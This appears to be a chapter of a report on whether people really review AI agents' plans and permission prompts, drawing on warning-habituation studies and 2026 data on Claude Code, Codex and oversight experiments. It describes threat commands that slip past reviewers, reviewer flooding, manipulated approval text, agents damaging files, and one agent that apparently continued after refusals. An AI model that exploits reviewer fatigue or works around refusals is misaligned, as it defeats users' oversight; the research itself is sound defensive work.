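The participants in these experiments had agreed to judge an AI's work, so most of them at least looked at it. But a user at home may approve a plan without reading it. Security researchers were studying this problem long before agents existed, because browsers and phones already required people to make security decisions.

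### Some warnings work

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how Firefox and Chrome users who had agreed to share data responded to 25.4 million real warnings. A malware warning means the site may install harmful software, and a phishing warning means it may be trying to steal passwords. An SSL warning means the browser can't confirm the site's identity. Someone may be intercepting the connection, but usually the site's owner has set something up wrongly. The table shows how often people clicked through to the site anyway.

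| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded most of the malware and phishing warnings, a larger share than earlier laboratory studies had suggested. In one of those studies, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

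The large gap between the browsers on SSL warnings doesn't necessarily mean that Chrome's users were more careless. Chrome gave people no way past 20% of its SSL warnings, often on important sites such as PayPal, compared with 1% in Firefox. Akhawe and Felt left those warnings out, and they estimate that this could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap. Firefox also remembered when a user had accepted a site, but Chrome asked again on every visit. Suppose someone turns away from one faulty site and visits another nine times. Firefox shows two warnings and records a click-through rate of 50%, while Chrome shows ten and records 90%, although the person did the same thing in both. (The Firefox figure for SSL also comes from only 10,976 warnings, all in pre-release versions.)

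Requiring more clicks didn't seem to deter people. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users bypassed the warnings more often.

A click-through rate can't show whether someone ignored a warning or correctly judged it to be a false alarm. But 47% of the people who clicked through Chrome's SSL warning did so within 1.5 seconds, and people opened the "Help me understand" explanation on only 1.6% of these warnings. Technical skill didn't reliably make people more careful. Linux users, whom Akhawe and Felt assume to be more skilled on average, clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. Yet Linux offers no extra protection against phishing.

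### Permission lists and licence agreements

Android's old permission screen resembled a plan preview more closely than a browser warning does. Before installing an app, the user saw a list of what the app would be able to do and had to accept the whole list or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones (*Android Permissions*, 2012).

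In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The researchers also watched people, and could assess the attention of 24 of them. Four looked at the list of permissions, ten knew about it but didn't look, and ten didn't know it existed. Three of those who knew about it but didn't look said they used to.

Reading the list wouldn't have been enough, because few people understood it. Only 8 of 302 survey participants (3%) answered all three questions about permissions correctly, although the marking was strict and about half of all answers were at least partly right. Some of the mistakes came from the list's large headings. Android put the permission to call phone numbers under "Services that cost you money". Of those who saw it, 32% thought the app could charge their credit card, and 35% realised that it could make calls.

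People also had trouble working out what an app could *not* do. The researchers asked the 25 people in the laboratory study whether an app they used could send text messages without their knowledge. Only nine answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. To conclude from the list that an app can't send texts, a user has to know that Android has a separate permission for sending them. Similarly, a plan with no deletion step is reassuring only if the reader knows that the agent would have listed one.

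The list did help some people. Five of the 25 could describe cancelling an installation because of the permissions, although two of them understood very little of what the permissions meant.

People may also accept a dialog because it looks like something they always accept. For *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed variants of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it without thinking. Polite requests and button text that presented the decision as voluntary made people less likely to consent. Böhme and Köpsell suspect that years of compulsory licence agreements trained people to accept.

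### How attention wears off

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) relies on a theory that the brain forms a model of a stimulus the first time it appears and automatically compares later stimuli with that model. The brain responds less if they match, and attention returns if something is different. People don't choose to do this and may not notice it happening.

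Vance and colleagues showed 15 people computer warnings in a brain scanner on five consecutive days while a camera tracked their eyes. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest changed in appearance, for example by turning red or jiggling. Activity in the brain's visual areas fell as people saw the same warnings again within a session. People's eyes paused at an average of 9.1 points on a warning on the first day, but only 7.4 on the fifth. Attention only partly recovered overnight, and it declined more slowly for the warnings that changed.

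Seeing hundreds of images a day in a scanner is very different from using a phone, so the researchers also built an Android app store. They had 102 students install and rank three apps from it every weekday for three weeks. They told the students to reject any app that asked to charge purchases to their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these rules before starting. On average, they saw fewer than five permission warnings a day.

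At first, the students rejected 87% of the apps with forbidden permissions. After three weeks, those whose warnings always had the same design rejected 55%, and those whose warnings kept changing design rejected 76%. The students knew what to look for, so lack of knowledge can't explain the decline.

Besides weaker attention, another possible explanation is that the students learned that installing a forbidden app did no harm, since nobody's photos disappeared. But at the end they still rated the forbidden permissions as very worrying, at about 6 out of 7. Also, a new colour or animation after three weeks would probably attract attention, but it would be odd if it made the danger seem more real.

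In three further experiments, two in the field and one with brain imaging, habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to security warnings that looked similar, even ones people had never seen before. This can happen even when people can consciously tell the two apart. A user who dismisses harmless pop-ups all day may therefore pay little attention to the first serious warning.

### What helped, and by how much

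Changing the design left the students' rejection rate 21 points higher after three weeks, but it still fell by 11 points. The experiment doesn't show whether the benefit would last for months.

Another approach is to make the important part of a dialog hard to skip. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues paid people to answer the same dialog repeatedly for several minutes. At first people could only answer "yes", and a status line counted the dialogs so far. Then the line changed to say that pressing "no" would end the task early. With an ordinary dialog, only 14% of people noticed the first time the new message appeared. When people had to wait for an animation to finish, drag the mouse across the line or retype it before they could press "yes", between 44% and 74% noticed, and retyping worked best.

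Highlighting the line in yellow on black, without slowing people down, barely helped in this test. It had worked surprisingly well in another experiment, where people saw the dialog only once. A bold design may therefore work well in a short trial of a new product but stop working once users get used to it.

Forced attention can also make people refuse everything more often. In another of their experiments, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had a game ask for permission either to store a website cookie, which is harmless, or to access every file on the computer. The results for four versions of the dialog were:

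| Dialog | Allowed the cookie | Allowed access to all files | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57% | 51% | 7 points |
| Animated highlight, 5-second delay | 36% | 27% | 9 points |
| Animated highlight, 10-second delay | 24% | 19% | 5 points |
| Retype the permission | 23% | 7% | 16 points |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.) The last column is the same measure as $G$, the gap between how often a reviewer approves sound and flawed plans. With the ten-second delay, far fewer people gave away access to all their files, but people were no better at telling the two requests apart. Retyping did best, but only about 30 people saw each request that way, and its advantage was statistically clear only when the researchers left out people who knew what they were allowing. Few users would put up with retyping for every request. Dragging the mouse is quicker but still added three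 or four seconds each time, even after practice.

Showing fewer warnings saves people time. Vance and colleagues describe a later experiment by Bravo-Lillo's group in which showing a dialog more often cut the share of people who immediately noticed a change in it to a third. The browser data fit this finding. People clicked through Chrome's most common type of SSL error fastest and most often, 81.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for expired certificates. Felt and colleagues recommended that Android stop showing permissions that carry no clear risk, such as connecting to a Bluetooth device.

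Designers can also make the safe choice easier. In 2014 Google redesigned Chrome's SSL warning with visual cues that steered people towards leaving the site. The share of people who heeded the warning rose from 37% to 62%, so millions more users a month stayed away from a possibly unsafe site. Google's researchers had mainly wanted people to understand the warning better, but they failed at that.

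For a browser warning, that may be good enough, because leaving is nearly always safe. But the same methods can steer people towards a choice that isn't in their interest. *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems* (Machuletz and Böhme, 2019) tested cookie dialogs on 150 university students. Those who saw a highlighted "select all" button agreed to more uses of their data than those who didn't. They were also worse at remembering what they had chosen, and regretted it more often. A maker that puts a large, bright "approve" button under an agent's plan will probably get more approvals, but those approvals will be weak evidence that users agree with the plan.

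People may also find a request easier to judge if the app makes it when it needs the permission. Felt and colleagues point out that a permission list shown before installation doesn't explain what the app will use each permission for. If a map app asks for the phone's location when the user presses "find me", the reason is obvious. Android's designers chose to ask before installation because they feared that frequent requests would teach people to press "OK" every time. Felt and colleagues found that people ignored the list anyway, but they didn't test whether requests made during use worked better.

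The exact moment a message appears matters too, since people are bad at handling interruptions. Pindrop, a security company, reports on a talk by Vance about work with Chrome's engineers to show messages at quieter times, such as just after a video ends. People were significantly less likely to ignore these messages. An agent that is about to delete something can't always wait for a quiet moment, but it can often pause until the user is ready to look.

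### When ignoring warnings makes sense

All these remedies make sense only if people ought to pay more attention. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that users are often right to ignore security advice, because following it takes more time than it saves. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year, and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. That averages six minutes per user per year, or just under one second a day. A precaution that takes each user more than a second a day therefore uses more time than it saves, even if it prevents every attack.

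Herley applied the same reasoning to phishing. He estimated direct losses in the United States at $60 million a year, or about 33 cents for each adult online. If all 180 million of them spent one minute a day checking web addresses, their time would be worth $15.9 billion a year at twice the minimum wage. Banks also refunded most victims, so many users had little money to lose. Herley found no evidence that an SSL warning had ever saved anyone from harm, and as far as he could tell, practically all such warnings were false alarms.

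People's behavior in browsers partly supports him. Nearly all malware and phishing warnings were correct, and people heeded most of them. People were much more likely to ignore SSL warnings, which were often wrong. But a warning's design also matters, since Google got many more people to heed its SSL warning by redesigning it.

The argument has two other weaknesses. Attackers avoided setting off SSL warnings, as Herley notes, so the warnings may have prevented attacks that never appear in the statistics. If habituation spreads between similar dialogs, a person who sensibly ignores a hundred false alarms may also miss the real one. Herley claims only that the advice has to be worth the effort, not that it is useless.

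The same test works for an agent's plan. Let $c$ be the time it takes to read a plan, $q$ the share of plans with a harmful step, $r$ the share of those steps that the reader catches, and $H$ the time or money lost when one gets through. If we ignore the cost of rejecting sound plans, reading is worthwhile when

$$c < q \cdot r \cdot H$$

Suppose reading a plan takes 30 seconds, one plan in 200 contains a harmful step, and the user catches 30% of those steps. The user then spends about five and a half hours reading 667 plans for each harm prevented. That time is well spent if it prevents the loss of every family photo, which no bank will refund, but not if it prevents a badly named folder. So it makes sense to read plans that could do serious damage and skim the rest, provided the user can tell them apart.

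The result also depends on the reader's skill. If $r$ is close to zero, reading for safety is a waste of time, however bad the harm. People who can't tell a sound plan from a flawed one, like the participants who judged plans for everyday tasks, could reasonably stop reading. Telling them to be more careful wouldn't help unless the plan also became easier to judge.

### How an agent's plan differs from a warning

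No one in these studies was approving an agent's plan, and most of the studies are more than ten years old. Some of their lessons probably apply to approving plans better than others.

Forcing people to look at one line of a warning worked because the researchers knew which line mattered. A plan is usually longer, and the danger could be in any step or in something the plan leaves out. People are also unlikely to retype ten steps before letting an agent tidy a folder. The method could still work for a single consequential step, if the software can identify it.

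Each plan is also written for a particular task, so the user sees new text each time. The evidence from the app store suggests that new text doesn't prevent habituation. The warnings in the group whose rate fell from 87% to 55% listed different permissions for different apps, and only the design stayed the same. Plans that always appear in the same box above the same button may become just as easy to ignore.

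The user also can't rely on other people to check an agent's plan, because the plan is specific to the task and the user may be the only person who ever sees it. With app permissions, a few careful readers could protect many others by writing reviews. Six of the 25 people that Felt and colleagues interviewed had learned about permissions from reviews of an app.

Finally, the user asked for the plan, whereas a warning interrupts them. They therefore have a reason to read the plan, at least to check that the agent understood the request, but also a reason to approve it, because they want the work done and refusing delays it. A browser shows a warning only when it has detected a possible problem, and it recommends going back. An agent may show a plan before every task, dangerous or not, so seeing one gives the user no reason to be more careful than last time.

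## Do people read what an agent asks them to approve?

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. Both figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that auto mode would become the default for most new sessions. Anthropic used the 97% figure to argue for the change because it thinks a rate that high suggests many users click through by reflex.

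That may well be true, but the 97% is weak evidence for it.

### Most requests are harmless

A careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions that OpenAI's coding agent Codex took inside the company. With manual approval, 720 of these actions would have interrupted the user. An automatic reviewer refused 7 of the 720. If those 7 were the only ones that deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would have approved 99% of the 720, a higher share than Claude Code's users approve.

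An approval rate reveals little about whether people read the prompts, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two users each see 1,000 prompts, one of which is dangerous. The first user reads them all and refuses the dangerous one, along with 3% of the harmless ones, perhaps because they would rather do the job another way. The second reads nothing and refuses 3% at random. The first user approves 969 prompts and the second approves 970.

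The same illustration shows how rarely a user sees a dangerous request. Anthropic says it prompts developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, so suppose a user answers 50 prompts a day, five days a week.

| Dangerous prompts (invented) | Average time between them | Chance of a week with none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 working days | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 working days | 78% |
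| 1 in 10,000 | 200 working days | 98% |

Nobody knows what share of approval requests should be refused, but it is probably below 1 in 100. OpenAI's reviewer refused about 1% of requests, and Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a model to grade nearly a million actions by customers' agents, and the model classified 0.8% as irreversible. The paper's example of an irreversible action was sending an email to a customer, which the user may well have wanted to do.

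If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who refuses 3% of the harmless ones makes about 30 unnecessary refusals for every dangerous request. Each unnecessary refusal delays the work, while approving without reading nearly always does no harm. People therefore learn from experience to stop reading, even if they understand the risk.

Rarity may also make the dangerous request harder to notice. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people found 58% of targets when half the trials contained one, but only 40% when a tenth did. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* confirms the effect and attributes most of the misses to mind wandering. Screeners face much lower rates: well under 1% of cancer screenings and airport bag checks contain what the screener is looking for, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role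 of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

Judging a command is different from searching an image, and the effect may not apply to everyone. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts were more willing to report a fracture when fractures were common, which is the usual pattern, but novices were more willing when fractures were rare. The statistical evidence for this difference was fairly weak, but the result is still a reason not to assume that laypeople react to rarity as trained screeners do.

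### What a rejected plan means

The 39% is better evidence that people read plans, since someone who approved everything unread would never reject one. It doesn't show that they find dangers. A user may reject a plan because it uses a different tool from the one they had in mind, or because reading it made them realise they want something else. Rejecting a plan is also easy, since the agent hasn't started yet and the user can tell it to keep planning.

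People also care more about the decisions in a plan than about those in a permission prompt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimates that users make about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. So users probably have an opinion about what is in a plan, while a permission prompt usually concerns something they have left to the agent.

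Anthropic doesn't report separate rejection rates for sound and flawed plans. Users may reject both at the same rate, which would give a $G$ of 0, as in the experiment by He and colleagues.

### Users who turn the prompts off

The 97% covers only the prompts that people still see, and many users have arranged to see fewer. As of June 2026, 49.5% of those who run Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that lets it run certain commands without asking. Anthropic says that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow a whole programming language such as Python, which is nearly the same thing because a Python program can do almost anything. (It doesn't specify whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or of those with rules.) 62% of users had at some point turned off all permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the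 checks off.

Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI allowed every command that begins with "python". They also found a settings file that always allowed Codex to launch itself in a mode that asks for no approvals.

People who turn off the prompts can still supervise the agent. In Anthropic's data, people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Most of these interruptions were probably ordinary steering. People most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

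Agents have damaged some of these users' files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. The reports show that leaving the prompts on isn't enough if the user can't tell from a command what it will do to their files. They can't be used to estimate how risky it is to turn the prompts off, because they include only cases in which something went wrong.

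### One dangerous command in a long session

Approval rates can't show whether people would catch a dangerous request, so Anthropic ran an experiment. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

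Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The automated check that auto mode uses blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often one caught what the other missed, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the software check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it let through, so they were least useful for the commands that the software missed.

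They also refused fewer of the dangerous commands over time, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation is a likely cause, but people who approve everything unread may also make up a larger share of those who reach 50, because they get through more prompts.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so we can't calculate $G$ for them. If they refused 3%, as Claude Code's users do, their $G$ would be about 0.11, less than half the 0.23 that Kaufman and colleagues found for programmers judging AI-written assertions. After 50 prompts, $G$ would be about 0.02, close to approving at random.

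The 13.6% rate may not apply to real users. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had no files to lose, and they could reasonably assume that nothing in a test environment would do lasting damage. People in older laboratory studies of browser warnings gave similar reasons for clicking through. The experiment could also have made the testers look better than ordinary users, because they knew someone was evaluating them and because a dangerous command unrelated to the task should be easier to spot than one that seems to follow from it.

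Anthropic was also arguing for its own product. It chose which commands counted as clearly dangerous, and they may have been the kind its check handles well. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier evaluation in which the check missed 17% of 52 real cases where Claude had gone too far. It also calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The August announcement still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which makes sense only if some people review much better than the testers did.

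In a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But he points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting attacks. He also reproduces a chart whose caption calls the participants "paid developers". If that is right, they failed even though most probably knew what the commands would do.

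Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and they may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic advises. Manual sessions would then include more harm even if both kinds of review were equally good.

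Even with these doubts, the result is bad enough to matter. At the testers' rate, the user from the illustration who meets one dangerous prompt every 20 working days would stop one dangerous action every 147 working days and approve about six others in the meantime. If the true rate of stopping them were three times as high, the user would still approve more than half of the dangerous actions.

### When people know that threats are coming

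In one browser game, players supervise a coding agent and approve or deny its commands against the clock. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the players knew the game was testing whether they could spot them.

The average player caught about two-thirds of the threats, nearly five times the share that Anthropic's testers caught. The miss rate depended heavily on the kind of threat:

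| Kind of threat | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious destruction | Deleting everything on the computer | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes | Adding a hidden scheduled job | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running unknown code | Installing a package whose name imitates a real one | 33.4% |
| Reading beyond the project | Opening a file of cloud credentials | 35.0% |

Players caught 88% of the obviously destructive commands, so many people can recognise such a command when they are looking for one. This makes it more likely that inattention explains much of the testers' failure. We can't be sure, because Anthropic's announcement gives no examples of its dangerous commands, and the two groups differed in other ways. Many of the players probably came from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where the game had attracted interest.

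Some players caught every threat by refusing a lot. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands. In 45% of cases, players blocked a routine command that deletes a program's old build files, probably because it begins with the same letters as the command that wipes a disk. By contrast, 7% of players approved everything.

The threat players missed most often was *npm run analyze*, which 64.7% of them approved. The command runs whatever script the project stores under the name "analyze". In the game, that script sent data to an outside server. The agent's log, just above the prompt, showed the full script. Players missed this threat and two similar ones 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to send data out or run unknown code.

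Those players had been warned, and the evidence was on the screen, but the request looked routine. Risky commands in real prompts can look routine too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of *python3 setup.py*, which looks like an ordinary installation command but runs whatever the file contains.

Miss rates also rose towards the end of a play, which fits the decline among Anthropic's testers, but Wauters says players may simply have hurried as time ran out. He also warns that threats are far rarer in everyday work, so the game is better for comparing threats than for estimating how often people miss them in practice.

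### What practitioners say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked people who use agents at work how they handle agents' requests for approval. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. (Some people chose more than one answer.) A third had become less careful over time.

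Of those asked about the reasoning that agents display as they work, 42.1% also said they sometimes reduce or skip their review of it because of time, fatigue or too much information. That reasoning often explains why the agent wants to run a command. One interviewee said that reading everything defeats the purpose of a faster tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said they got used to similar requests and "stopped caring".

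These are people's own accounts, and people tend to overstate how careful they are. Salerno and colleagues think the true share who have become less careful is probably higher than a third. The participants were also volunteers, many from the researchers' contacts and from online communities, so they may have stronger views about permissions than most users.

Among practitioners, 76.6% say they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% say they do so when a request is unexpected. This is sensible because attention is limited and it reserves the effort for requests that could do serious damage. Someone who works this way can approve 97% of prompts and still be supervising the agent.

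The strategy fails when a dangerous request looks ordinary, like `npm run analyze`. It also relies on the user knowing what is normal for the task. An experienced programmer may wonder why an agent needs the network to fix a spelling mistake, but the request won't seem odd to someone who has never fixed a program.

Even people who read requests carefully and refuse some of them may not know whether the agent has respected their refusals. One interviewee refused several requests while debugging with Codex, and the agent then stopped asking but kept working. He couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around his refusals.

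### How far this carries over to laypeople

Most of this evidence comes from programmers, but a growing share of the people who see these prompts are not programmers. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that knowledge workers made up about 20% of Codex users in June and that their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. Claude Code's users include people in finance, design, management and law, so the 97% approval rate covers some laypeople, but Anthropic hasn't published separate rates for them.

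The best direct evidence about laypeople is more encouraging. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people who didn't work in the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. In one group, 34 people had to approve or deny each of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the agent's assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them. Every request described the action in ordinary language, including any recipient or amount of money.

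The participants approved 94.1% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of the others, which gives a $G$ of 0.54. That is far better than the programmers who judged AI-written assertions, and better than any plausible figure for Anthropic's testers. The result for each unnecessary action was:

| Action outside the task | Approved |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% |
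| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% |

Excluding the phone call, which many people would consider helpful, the approval rate for unnecessary actions falls to 32%. Some of the remaining approvals may have been deliberate, since a participant might think the insurance was worth $12. But a third of people let the agent permanently delete a file that nobody had asked it to touch, even though the agent plainly described the deletion in its request.

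People were no stricter when they had fewer prompts to answer. In another group, an AI model automatically approved eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to the participants. Seven of those ten went beyond the task, so unnecessary actions made up 70% of the requests, compared with 39% in the first group. The participants approved 46.1% of these unnecessary actions, slightly more than the first group did.

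Laypeople did well in this experiment partly because the requests concerned their own wishes. They have much less basis for judging a shell command, and would probably do worse than the programmers in Wauters's game. Yan's participants could also rely on the descriptions, but in practice the text of an approval request can be manipulated. For instance, a tool's maker can give the tool a misleading name.

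Knowledge of software seems unlikely to protect anyone from fatigue. Vance and colleagues saw students become less careful with app permissions over three weeks, and the software practitioners describe the same decline in themselves. There is little reason to expect laypeople to stay careful for longer. Yan's experiment couldn't test this, because unnecessary actions were common and the first group spent less than two and a half minutes on all 18 requests, whereas Anthropic's testers did worst after 50.

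## Is approving a plan better than approving each action or watching the agent work?

People who have answered fifty permission prompts hardly look at the next one, so it makes sense to ask them less often. In the photo job, the user could approve every copy and deletion, watch the agent work, or approve one plan at the start. Approving a plan takes one decision, made before anything has gone wrong. But the agent has the least information at that point, and it may not follow the plan. The evidence modestly favours approving a plan, provided the agent asks again just before it does anything irreversible.

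### Fewer bad actions, but little help in stopping them

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison. In the study, 48 people oversaw agents on live websites using four strategies, which differed in how the person and agent divided the work and how closely the person stayed involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies had a weaker advantage in helping people stop such actions once they were visible.

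A plan can greatly reduce harm just by making harmful attempts rarer, even if users stop no larger a share of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent attempts a harmful action in 40 of 100 runs without a plan and in 20 of 100 with one, and that users stop 30% of these attempts either way. Harm then occurs in 28 runs without a plan and 14 with one. To get the same result without a plan, users would have to stop 65% of the attempts, far more than most people managed in the experiments on permission prompts.

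The cause of the difference is less clear. Users may have corrected misunderstandings before the agent started, and a non-expert can catch that kind of mistake. But an agent may also behave better because it has a plan, even if nobody reads it. All four models that Liu and colleagues tested fixed more bugs with a plan in their instructions, and no user had approved that plan. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare runs that use the same plans with and without a user's review.

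None of the four strategies was best on every subjective measure, and people's trust in the agent depended on the context. To step in, people needed the controls to do so, and they also had to recognise, while the agent was working, that a decision was needed at that moment.

### Watching an agent on deceptive websites

Someone who watches an agent can see things that nobody could have put in the plan, such as a box that a shop has pre-ticked to share the customer's data. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well people avoid such tricks, using 16 websites they had built with one deceptive design each. Each of the 22 participants did a task on eight of the sites and watched recordings of OpenAI's browser agent Operator doing the tasks on the other eight. They could pause a recording or skip the rest if they disagreed with the agent.

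Tang and colleagues' table shows that people did better as supervisors in ten of the 16 tasks, not the 14 they report. In four tasks nobody fell for the trick either way, and in the other two the supervisors did worse. On average across the tasks, people avoided the trick 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising.

Much of that improvement probably came from the agent. When the researchers tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the tricks and stopped to ask the user about the other five. The table shows those five separately.

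| Deceptive design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful settings selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Important information made to look irrelevant | 20% | 33% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Average of the other 11 | 90% | 98% |

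If Operator behaved the same way in the recordings, supervisors could avoid those 11 tricks just by letting it carry on. In the five tasks where it left the decision to the user, supervisors avoided the trick 54% of the time on average, which was better than the 33% when they worked alone. Only about 11 people did each task in each way, so the drop for registration could easily be due to chance.

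Supervisors often avoided a trick without noticing it, because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This was a sensible precaution, but they lost nothing by ending the task, whereas a real customer would go without the product.

Supervising also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when supervising, compared with 59% when they did the task themselves. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." The screen showed the agent's written plan on one side and its actions on the other. Eight people described switching between the two and often missing actions while doing so. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made its choices.

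They were more attentive when the agent explicitly asked for confirmation, for instance before placing an order, and almost always checked. This doesn't contradict the evidence on approval fatigue, because each person supervised only eight short tasks. It suggests that a few well-placed requests for confirmation may get more careful attention than an hour of watching. The experiment can't show whether watching is better or worse than approving a plan, because it compared supervising an agent with doing the task oneself.

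### How often to stop

A user can confirm an agent's work at some points along the way, instead of approving everything at the start or approving every step. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) treats the timing of confirmations as a scheduling problem. Confirming every step is tedious, but if the user checks only at the end, one early mistake can force the agent to start again.

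A simplified version shows how the trade-off works. Suppose each step takes time $t$ and goes wrong with a small probability $p$. The user checks after every $k$ steps, and each check takes time $c$. If a check reveals a mistake, the agent redoes everything from that step on, which is $(k+1)/2$ steps on average. The time lost per step is then roughly

$$\frac{c}{k} + p\,t\,\frac{k+1}{2}$$

and it is smallest when

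$$k = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{p\,t}}$$

If a step takes 10 seconds, a check takes 20 seconds and 1 step in 100 goes wrong, the user should check every 20 steps. On a 100-step job, checking and redoing work would take about three and a half minutes. With a single check at the end, it would take about nine minutes, and with a check after every step, 34 minutes.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues had 48 people try a schedule from their own, more detailed model. The schedule shortened tasks by 13.5% on average compared with confirming only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred it.

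This way of choosing the schedule assumes that a mistake only wastes time. That works for a badly formatted spreadsheet, but an agent that deletes the only copy of a photo can't restore it by redoing the step. The user has to approve that deletion beforehand, whatever the best interval between checks for the rest of the job. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) makes a similar argument about legal risk. If an agent's irreversible actions would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, reviewing them afterwards isn't enough, and the system needs a way for people to intervene in time.

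To make the waiting less annoying, the same paper suggests that the software hold back only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval and let the agent continue with the others. In the photo job, the agent could keep copying photos while it waited for permission to delete the originals. The software would check whether anything had changed before resuming the delayed steps.

Asking a person to review too many actions can also make the system less safe, according to *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which models the reviewer as someone who gets tired. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests. Makers therefore have to choose which actions the user should review. Chen, Liu and colleagues want them to decide explicitly whether to require review for money transfers, deletions, passwords, changes to permissions and messages to other people.

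### What experienced users combine

Experienced users rarely rely on one kind of control. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Almost all the developers used agents several times a week.

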